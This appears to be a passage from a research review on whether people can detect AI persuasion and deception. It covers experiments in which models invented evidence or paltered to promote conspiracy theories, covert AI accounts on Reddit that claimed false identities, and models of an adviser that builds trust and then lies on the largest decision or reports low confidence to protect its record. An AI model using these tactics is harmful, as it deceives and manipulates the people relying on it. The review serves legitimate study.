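Participants in the 2026 experiments had little chance to consider the source, since they did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, let alone who had written its instructions. Information about the source does make some difference. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected an economic misconception that each of 2,144 Americans held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Most of the effect remained, but participants were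 not necessarily careless to be persuaded, because the corrections were meant to be accurate.

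## Whether listeners can tell when an AI is misleading them

Someone who drops a misconception after an accurate correction has shown good judgment only if a made-up story would have been less likely to persuade them. To test this, researchers need to have the same AI argue for both true and false conclusions.

### The same AI on both sides

In the experiments behind Costello and colleagues' finding that AI can spread conspiracy theories, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against each theory. An AI fact-checker later rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

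The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, but the difference in size could be due to chance. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. There was no comparison group, but in earlier experiments people who talked with an AI about something unrelated barely changed their belief.

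On average, then, the truth had no clear advantage. About a quarter of the checkable claims GPT-4o made in favour of the theories were false, but participants did not judge it more harshly for this. In the first experiment, those who talked with the misleading AI rated its arguments as stronger and reported learning more than those who talked with the debunking AI. The two groups rated their AI as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI in general rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the debunking ones. Participants already half believed their theory, so they may have preferred an AI that agreed with them.

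Participants in these experiments had little basis for judging whether claims were plausible, because the researchers had selected people whose beliefs were near the middle of the scale. Mercier could fairly say that his theory predicts only weak protection in such cases. But under his theory people also weigh arguments, and one side should have had better ones. A persuader that can invent evidence gets around this check, since its argument would be good if the evidence were real.

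Debunking did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But part of the difference may come from the limits of the scale, since someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. The average participant started at 55.

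The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. People who had just accepted a falsehood were evidently still open to evidence against it. But the correction came within minutes, and the researchers knew what the first AI had said. If the energy company's assistant misleads Marta, the company is unlikely to arrange a similar correction.

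### Misleading people with accurate facts

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its conversations promoting conspiracy theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, while its conversations debunking them still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Debunking's advantage over promotion grew from 1 point to about 6, although nothing had made the listeners more careful.

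Part of the change came from the model refusing to argue for the theory. It refused in about 15 per cent of the conversations, often arguing against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points in those cases. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect, although only about 6 per cent of its claims were false. It did this by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so listeners who checked each claim would have found little wrong.

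The fourth experiment used four models that were among the best at the time, and the researchers again allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was told to increase it. The other three models usually complied.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
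|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |

Gemini made the highest share of false claims and was the only one of the three models that was better at debunking the theories than promoting them. This would be expected if listeners were vigilant, but Grok made nearly as many false claims and was slightly better at promoting the theories. The three models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish whether vigilance explains the results.

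People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Misleading conversations with Claude and Grok raised it by about 9 points, which could be chance, and those with Gemini had no detectable effect. People apparently hesitate to vouch for a claim that could embarrass them, even when an AI has made them more confident in it privately. This fits Sperber's view that listeners' vigilance keeps speakers careful, though nobody in the experiment published their post.

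Participants who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. The finding about frequent users counts against Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. But frequent users resisted true and false arguments alike, which is stubbornness and doesn't show that they could tell the two apart.

### A quiz with money at stake

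People might check more carefully when mistakes cost them money. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Most questions had a known answer, and some asked for forecasts. Some participants worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The partner argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Human partners also earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

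| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Participants chose the answer Claude recommended 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Most of that gap would have existed without any persuasion, because people working alone got 70 per cent of the answers right, so the gap is not strong evidence of discernment.

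A fairer measure compares each effect with the room there was for it. Truthful persuasion could improve only the 30 per cent of answers that people would have got wrong alone, and deceptive persuasion could spoil only the 70 per cent they would have got right. For Claude, the net effects were

truthful: 12.2 ÷ 29.8 = 41%

deceptive: 15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 22%

By this measure, Claude corrected errors about twice as readily as it created them. This is what one would expect if listeners check claims for plausibility, since people who know an answer are harder to talk out of it than people who are guessing. The corresponding figures for human persuaders are 26 and 11 per cent, so the truth had a slightly larger relative advantage when a person was arguing. Maynard and Kubsch would predict a difference in this direction, but it is too small to rely on.

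With each question, quiz takers also became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude towards a wrong answer, while their willingness to follow it towards right ones did not clearly change. After participants had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found similar learning, although that model's deceptive arguments reduced accuracy by 17.5 points overall.

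Liu and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance, but the results are some of the best evidence that people adjust to an unreliable AI without help. The quiz made adjusting unusually easy, because the AI argued for the wrong answer half the time and on subjects where people often knew better. Participants who know nothing about a subject would have no way to tell that the AI was misleading them.

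### Revealing the persuader's purpose

People who cannot spot a falsehood can still discount a source that has a reason to mislead them, as participants did in the earlier study of advisers' bonuses. The participants who discussed conspiracy theories knew they were talking to an AI, but they had no information about which side it would take or why.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Just before that date, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a disclosure protects people. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the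 chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the label. In the third group, disclosing intent cut the rise to 6.3 points. Disclosing intent was estimated to reduce the rise in support on all 60 policy issues in the experiment.

The AI label gave people almost no new information. Between 98 and 99 per cent of participants in every group recognised that they had talked with an AI, and 30 per cent of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Disclosing the chatbot's intent gave people information they could not easily have worked out, because the chatbot was hiding it.

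Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described how such information works in their 1994 theory of persuasion knowledge, which is a listener's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how they are doing it. Once Marta knows that the assistant's job is to sell heat pumps, its question about her draughty windows looks less like concern and more like preparation for a sales pitch. She can then consider why it is asking as well as how to answer.

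Participants' answers fit this explanation. Intent disclosure increased persuasion knowledge by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and people reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not become noticeably angrier or cut the conversation short. But the researchers asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so the answers cannot prove that awareness caused the resistance.

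A more general warning can also reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The researchers told some participants that operators can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side. All participants then discussed housing policy or another political question with a model that was trying to change their views. Warnings reduced the change in views by 48 per cent (plausible range 37 to 60 per cent). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

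The general warning worked and the label did not, probably because the warning mentioned a possible motive. People seem to know they are talking to an AI without considering that somebody may have told it what to say. This supports the earlier conclusion that people think about motives mainly when something draws attention to them, and it suggests that motivational vigilance works on AI once people have a motive to consider.

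### Why people may argue less with an AI

Resistance also depends on whether people think arguing is worthwhile. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model tried to change people's minds about questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less, using fewer words like "but" and "however", and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking with a person.

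In pilot studies, people said that an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinion, so they saw little point in arguing. The AI's advantage shrank when researchers told participants that it was open to persuasion or asked them to try to persuade it, and disappeared when participants could not reply.

These results are compatible with the failure of the AI label. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, so any loss of resistance would have affected all three groups. The results are harder to reconcile with the finding, reported earlier, that conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs equally whether or not people knew their partner was an AI. Perhaps people who care about a subject argue with any partner, human or AI. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered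 Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes participants in the 2024 conspiracy experiment who did resist, including one who accused the chatbot of believing anything it read.

Arguing back is also different from checking. Tomaino explains that people who argue produce more reasons for the opinion they already hold, which makes them harder to persuade whether or not they are right. Someone who listens to an AI without objecting may therefore be more open to both good and bad arguments. Asking people to argue more would not necessarily help them tell good arguments from bad ones.

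### Resistance without discernment

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Orchinik and Rand, measured how much people changed their views on political questions that usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. Neither study tested whether warnings weakened false arguments more than true ones.

A warning that weakens both equally can leave people worse informed. Suppose chatbots move people by 12 points towards whatever they argue, and that 90 per cent of what they argue is true. The average movement towards the truth is then

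0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 points

and a warning that halved every effect would reduce it to 4.8. A warning that halved only the effect of false arguments would raise it to 10.2. But the benefit would disappear if the warning also weakened true arguments by more than about 0.7 points. If believing a falsehood did three times as much harm as believing a truth did good, the warning could afford to weaken true arguments by 2 points. When most of what a chatbot argues is false, even a warning that halves everything helps.

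Warnings can make accurate information less persuasive. When DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions, 34 per cent of participants who received no warning abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who received the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, which may have reflected partisan loyalty as much as careful checking.

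Ideally, people who know an AI's motive would discount some of its claims more than others. If Marta learns that the assistant has been told to recommend a heat pump to everyone, she should give its recommendation almost no weight and wonder what it has left out. She need not discount what it says about the size of the government grant, because she can look that up. In the earlier experiment with a corrupt politician, distrust helped people spot bad inferences without making them reject good ones, which gives some reason to hope that people can be this selective.

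To find out whether warnings about AI work that way, researchers would have to combine them with a design like Costello and colleagues', in which the AI argues for true conclusions with some people and false ones with others. The useful result would be

discernment = effect of true arguments − effect of false arguments

with and without the warning. Orchinik and Rand themselves call for work on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical. In their experiments, the warning did not clearly reduce trust in AI in general. That is encouraging, but people can keep their general trust in AI and still reject good arguments in a particular conversation.

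### Hidden motives and dishonest disclosures

Intent disclosure depends on the cooperation of whoever deploys the AI. A company that can legally stay silent has little reason to halve its own influence by disclosing, and a foreign intelligence agency would ignore a law requiring it. Listeners seem unable to detect undisclosed intent themselves, since Costello and colleagues' participants found an AI that was inventing evidence no more biased than one that was debunking.

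General warnings avoid this problem because they do not depend on the operator's honesty. But they would have to appear on every chatbot, including accurate ones, and people might soon stop noticing them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure may also become less effective as people get used to it. In each of these experiments, participants saw the warning in a single session with nothing else to do, so the results give little evidence of how people would respond after seeing it many times.

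Disclosures can also be false. Suppose the energy company describes its assistant as an independent adviser that earns nothing from a sale. If Marta believes this, the figures given earlier for a stranger's advice imply that she should be 69 per cent sure of its recommendation, when only 52 per cent is justified. She will be too confident, even though she reasoned correctly, because she was given false information about the adviser's motive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that the law should make such disclosures binding and open to audit.

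Opponents of an accurate chatbot can also misuse warnings. For example, a politician who dislikes what it says can call it biased, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that a few sentences like this would keep many people from giving up their misconceptions.

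## Whether persuasion measured in experiments carries over to ordinary life

Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion paid people to have a conversation with the persuader. Kalla tested what happens when nobody arranges that conversation, in a study where 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the participant's own view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. The rest did too, but afterwards had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

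Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The open conversation shows that people like these could be persuaded on this policy, so firm opinions can't explain why covert persuasion had so little effect. Suspicion of the chatbot's motive probably doesn't explain it either, because the chatbot hid its motive.

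A more likely explanation is that the policy seldom came up. Suppose only one participant in ten mentioned it, and the chatbot moved those participants as far as an open conversation would. The average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, even though nobody who heard the arguments resisted them. The average would be the same if every participant mentioned the policy and moved a tenth as far, but then people would have resisted well, so it's impossible to tell from the average alone which happened. Timing may also have contributed, since the open conversation came at the end, while the effects of earlier covert arguments had weeks to fade.

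Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion holds whether people resisted persuasion or had little exposure to it, but only resistance would be evidence of vigilance.

### Getting people to talk

As Simon argues, getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive once they listen. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments have volunteered to read long messages full of information, and that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views very strongly. In ordinary life a persuader needs people to agree to talk, to keep talking, and not to hear the other side before they act. Roughly,

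average effect = share who talk × effect on those who talk × share of the effect that survives

Suppose an energy company texts 10,000 householders to offer a chat with an AI assistant about heat pumps. If 2 per cent of them use the assistant, their views shift by 10 points, and half of that shift remains after boiler companies respond, the average effect across all 10,000 is 0.1 points.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated some of these quantities for politics. They bought advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk with a chatbot. When they offered a dollar for doing so, 8,253 people saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two, so fewer than one person in a hundred had anything like a conversation. The response may have been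 higher because a university ran the advertisements, and people tend to respond more to universities than to other organisations.

The researchers then compared the cost of winning a vote this way with the cost of doing it by video.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person reached | Assumed gain in support | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
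| Chatbot, through an invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

For the chatbot, "reached" means someone sent it at least one message. The cost per vote is the cost per person divided by the gain.

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that it would work just as well outside a survey, but that a video would keep only 1 per cent of its effect. In the experiment behind these figures, the chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points at first and 5 points a month later. The 1 per cent came from the most pessimistic of 12 experts the researchers consulted. The median expert expected a video to keep 14 per cent, which would bring its cost down to about $7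 per vote. That seems too low, given the earlier estimate of $200 per vote for television, but it shows how much the comparison depends on a guess. The calculation also counts a changed opinion on a policy as a vote, although campaigns just before a general election hardly change votes.

Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so chatbot conversations with all of them would gain roughly 5,500 votes. Showing the paid invitation to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 votes, while a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000. The invitation and the video advertising gained almost the same number of votes per person reached, because the researchers had assumed that a conversation was a hundred times as persuasive as a video, but only one in 113 people shown the invitation had a conversation.

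These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 were more persuasive than advertisements. Greater persuasiveness makes each conversation more valuable to a campaign, but it doesn't make people more likely to accept an invitation to talk.

People also dislike the idea of such conversations. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them, through a human or a chatbot, to inform or persuade them about an issue they cared about. In both countries, people found the outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom if it was openly persuasive, and also if a chatbot carried it out. Open persuasion and the use of a chatbot also each lowered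 trust in the organisation responsible. But using a chatbot did not consistently make people say they were less willing to take part, so they may disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still answer it.

### From opinions to actions

Even someone who accepts the invitation and changes their mind may not act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that asked them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The comparison group talked with an AI about something non-political. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

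The conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisation slightly, by about 8 pence on average in the first experiment. AI can therefore get people to act, as it did in the earlier contest with professional fundraisers, though signing a petition is a small commitment.

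Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the AI's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine all the methods.

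The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eight methods produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, and with so little variation, chance can hide a real relationship. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already supported it. This result is more informative, and the AI seems to have converted some opponents and got some supporters to sign.

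This matters for vigilance because a supporter has little to check. If Marta already wants a heat pump but never gets round to ordering one, the assistant can help her book an installer without changing any of her beliefs, so plausibility checking gives her no reason to object. Supporters' attention is probably also easier to get, since people are more likely to open messages from a cause they support. A campaign that only wanted to mobilise its supporters could avoid much of the difficulty that Simon and Tadepalli describe.

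### Covert persuaders on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), refers to fears that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

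*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that, for some comments, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The system then wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the one to post. The experimenters told the forum's moderators only after they had finished. When the moderators told members in April 2025, there was an outcry. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The experimenters' paper was withdrawn from public view.

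Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit let the moderators release. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed an identity, such as a trauma counsellor or a survivor. In 65 per cent it appealed to personal experience, and in 75 per cent to outside sources such as laws or research. It was more combative than human commenters and relied more on authority. Readers check whether a source is competent. A claim of personal experience helps the AI pass that check, and readers can hardly test the claim on an anonymous forum.

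The evidence that the comments worked is weaker. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reported that they changed minds more often than human comments did. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. The 33 accounts in the archive posted an average of 46 comments each, so if those totals are typical, about one in eight to one in four comments earned a delta. But a delta reflects only what a member chose to say in public, and the archive can't show which tactics earned it or whether the change of mind lasted.

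The experiment suggests that covert AI can persuade people outside a paid survey. But the attention problem hardly exists on r/ChangeMyView, because people who post there have asked strangers to argue with them and have agreed to read the replies. Few people give a campaign's text message the same attention.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli reports that campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns using AI to text voters. The systems, which campaigns supplied with approved material, could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one even though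 he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

Tadepalli reports that one campaign said 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. These figures support the attention argument, but they don't measure how many people changed their minds.

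Tadepalli also argues that if AI advertising had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of a point or less. AI may make advertisements cheaper, but an advertisement still can't answer a voter's objections, so its failure would be little evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation.

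An effective texting campaign would be just as hard to detect in polls. Suppose 1.7 per cent of voters replied, and the chatbot moved them by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation did in Kalla's experiment. The campaign would gain about 36 supporters for every 10,000 voters it texted. That gain would be too small for any ordinary poll to detect, but it could decide a very close race.

Tadepalli's other example is foreign influence campaigns. In 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used AI to reply to their own posts because no one else was replying. This is good evidence that those five operations failed to attract an audience, but weaker evidence about AI in late 2026 or about undetected operations.

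### What the lack of visible effects can prove

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in experiments does not translate into persuasion in ordinary life. The evidence on uninvited political messages partly supports this, since few people reply and the average effect is therefore small. But the people who do talk seem to change their minds about as readily as the experiments would suggest, at least in Kalla's study. Low exposure, rather than people's judgment, therefore protects them from these messages.

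That protection weakens when people bring their questions to an AI themselves. If Marta asks her AI assistant whether to replace her boiler, it already has her attention. She will probably keep talking until she has an answer, and she may not consult anyone else. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots and came to trust them.

Kalla's experiment partly tested this situation, because the chatbot argued only when participants raised the topic. But most people can go eight weeks without needing an answer about economic policy, while someone with a broken boiler needs advice that day. The small effect in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant could influence choices about products, money or health. Even for these choices, fewer persuaders can work through an assistant than can buy advertisements or send texts, because a campaign can't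 give instructions to an assistant that another company runs.

Outsiders would also have trouble noticing such persuasion. Suppose an assistant with 50 million users raised support for a policy among them from 50 to 51 per cent, a gain of half a million people. A simple experiment that asked people only once would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

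The company that runs the assistant could easily do such an experiment, and it already has the conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that chatbot companies own much of the data on how people use their products. Some users donate their chats to researchers, but these chats alone don't show what caused a change of opinion. So the absence of reported effects is good evidence against very large effects, which would probably show up in polls or sales, but weak evidence against small ones.

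Records of conversations would be more useful if the company had also assigned chatbots at random, as Kalla did. Researchers could then compare, among people who raised the topic, those whose chatbot argued with them and those whose chatbot did not. If the difference was close to the effect of an open conversation, low exposure would explain the small average effect. If it was still close to zero, it would mean that people had resisted arguments they heard.

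## Whether an adviser that is usually right can mislead when it matters

People who bring their questions to an assistant already give it their attention, and if its answers have been good for years, they probably trust it too. Vigilance is supposed to relax as a source proves reliable. Kubsch points out that scientists who checked everything their colleagues told them would have to do all the work themselves. But a listener who has stopped checking is easier to mislead.

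### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose it takes Marta £2 worth of time to check one of the assistant's answers, and acting on a wrong answer would cost her £100. Checking pays if

error rate × 100 > 2

which means that more than 2 per cent of the answers are wrong. If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers, leaving an answer unchecked costs her 10 pence on average, so she is right not to bother.

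A mistake about the heat pump might cost her £5,000. The threshold then falls to 0.04 per cent, which is below the same assistant's error rate. Leaving this answer unchecked would cost her £5 on average, so she should spend the £2 to check it.

This rule protects Marta only if she notices that the stakes have risen. Suppose the assistant asks how thick her loft insulation is and suggests entering "standard" if she doesn't know. The installer may use her answer to choose the size of the pump, even though the question looks trivial. The check also has to catch enough errors. If it would catch only 30 per cent of them, it would save her £1.50 on average, which is less than it costs.

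An error rate of one in 1,000 is also optimistic for some subjects. Kubsch cites a 2026 audit in which physicians judged that 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions were unsafe. If 5 per cent of answers are unsafe, a £2 check is worth making whenever an unsafe answer would do more than £40 worth of harm.

### The hostile adviser who tells the truth

The calculation assumes that the assistant is equally likely to be wrong whatever is at stake. But an adviser who wants to mislead can choose when to do it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives and can judge them only by what the adviser does. Advisers become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from using that reputation to mislead the listener.

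*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes Sobel's model and a later one by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque. In both, good advisers always tell the truth, while advisers whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tell the truth to build their reputation and sometimes lie to exploit it.

The best time to lie depends on what the adviser can gain now and later. Suppose Marta would stop listening to the energy company after one lie. The company could make £10 by misleading her about a boiler service this year, or £1,000 by misleading her about a heat pump next year. It does better to be honest about the service if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that she will still be asking for its advice next year. Once she has bought the heat pump, the company has little left to sell her, so it has little reason to protect her trust.

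Marta may therefore learn less from the assistant's record than she thinks. Suppose she starts out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant is working against her, and it then answers ten small questions correctly. If a hostile assistant would have lied about half the time, the chance that this one is hostile falls to about 1 in 9,000:

(0.1 × 0.5¹⁰) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.0001

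If a hostile assistant would also have answered all ten questions truthfully, the answers show that this assistant is competent but are not evidence of goodwill, and the chance that it is hostile is still 10 per cent. If a hostile assistant would then lie about the heat pump, trusting this one with the £5,000 decision costs Marta £500 on average, even though all its previous answers were right.

### Records that look better than they should

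A lie also damages an adviser's record only if somebody discovers it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model an online seller of used phones with a public honesty score. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is faulty and falls when a buyer discovers a lie, while undiscovered lies leave it unchanged. If the seller lies about half of its faulty phones and buyers discover one lie in ten, the score settles at around

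0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

although the seller is honest about only 50 per cent of the faulty phones.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin found that when the score adjusts slowly, the seller earns no more by repeatedly building it up and then exploiting it than by keeping it at one well-chosen level. Such cycles do earn more when demand is seasonal, because the score is then worth more at some times than at others. Marta's assistant is in a similar position to a seller with seasonal demand if most of her questions are minor but one, about a heat pump, is important.

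The seller gains nothing from managing its score if buyers know what share of lies is discovered and allow for it. Marta could try this by asking how she would have found out if the assistant had been wrong. She would have learned from her bills that a claim about her tariff was false, but nothing would have shown her that a claim about refrigerants was.

Users who allow for an adviser's dishonesty still cannot recover information that it never gave. Arghal and colleagues calculated that exaggerated confidence destroyed 68 per cent of what users could have gained by giving tasks to the AI. Even users who fully understood the AI's incentives could recover only 29 per cent of that loss, because its reports no longer contained enough information about which tasks it could do. In their model, users also see how well the AI performs only when they give it a task. An AI that predicts that it will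 fail can therefore sometimes protect its record by reporting low confidence, so that users don't give it the task.

Starting with small decisions and raising the stakes gradually is a sensible precaution, but a biased party can still go undetected until the largest decision. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a model in which the listener, rather than the adviser, may be biased. A biased party has a reason to behave well early on because most of the value of the relationship is still to come. With three decisions and a strong bias, the paper's formula puts about 5 per cent of the total stakes on the first decision, 19 per cent on the second and 76 per cent on the third. Some biased parties reveal themselves early, but the rest reach the last and largest decision, when they no longer have that reason to behave well.

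Watching for bias can also deprive listeners of good advice. Suppose an honest heating engineer who sells heat pumps concludes that one would suit Marta. A dishonest engineer would recommend one too, so the honest engineer might suggest a boiler to seem impartial and keep her trust for later. Morris showed that if honest advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice can convey no information.

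### How people rely on advice from AI

Older research on automation suggests that people become less vigilant when a machine is usually right. In a 2010 review of that research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention.

Recent evidence on moral advice fits less well with the idea that a good record makes people less vigilant. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had people discuss everyday moral dilemmas with a language model. Neither the model's past performance nor participants' judgments of its trustworthiness affected how persuasive it was. In a further study, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Participants seem to have judged each answer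 separately and accepted it if it looked good enough.

It is hardly reassuring when people ignore an adviser's good record, because they may ignore a bad one too. But moral dilemmas rarely have answers that anyone can confirm later, so an adviser's record on them is hard to assess. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where most questions had a known answer, people did become warier of an AI that misled them.

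*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79 per cent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. More than 60 per cent followed even high-stakes recommendations. Much of the advice may have been good, so these figures measure how much people rely on chatbots, not how often chatbots mislead them.

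Expertise may not protect people. Kubsch cites a 2025 study in which knowledge workers who placed more trust in AI engaged less critically with its output. Kubsch argues that a knowledgeable person who trusts AI too much can do more harm than an uninformed person who checks its output, because others will mistake the AI's errors for expert opinion.

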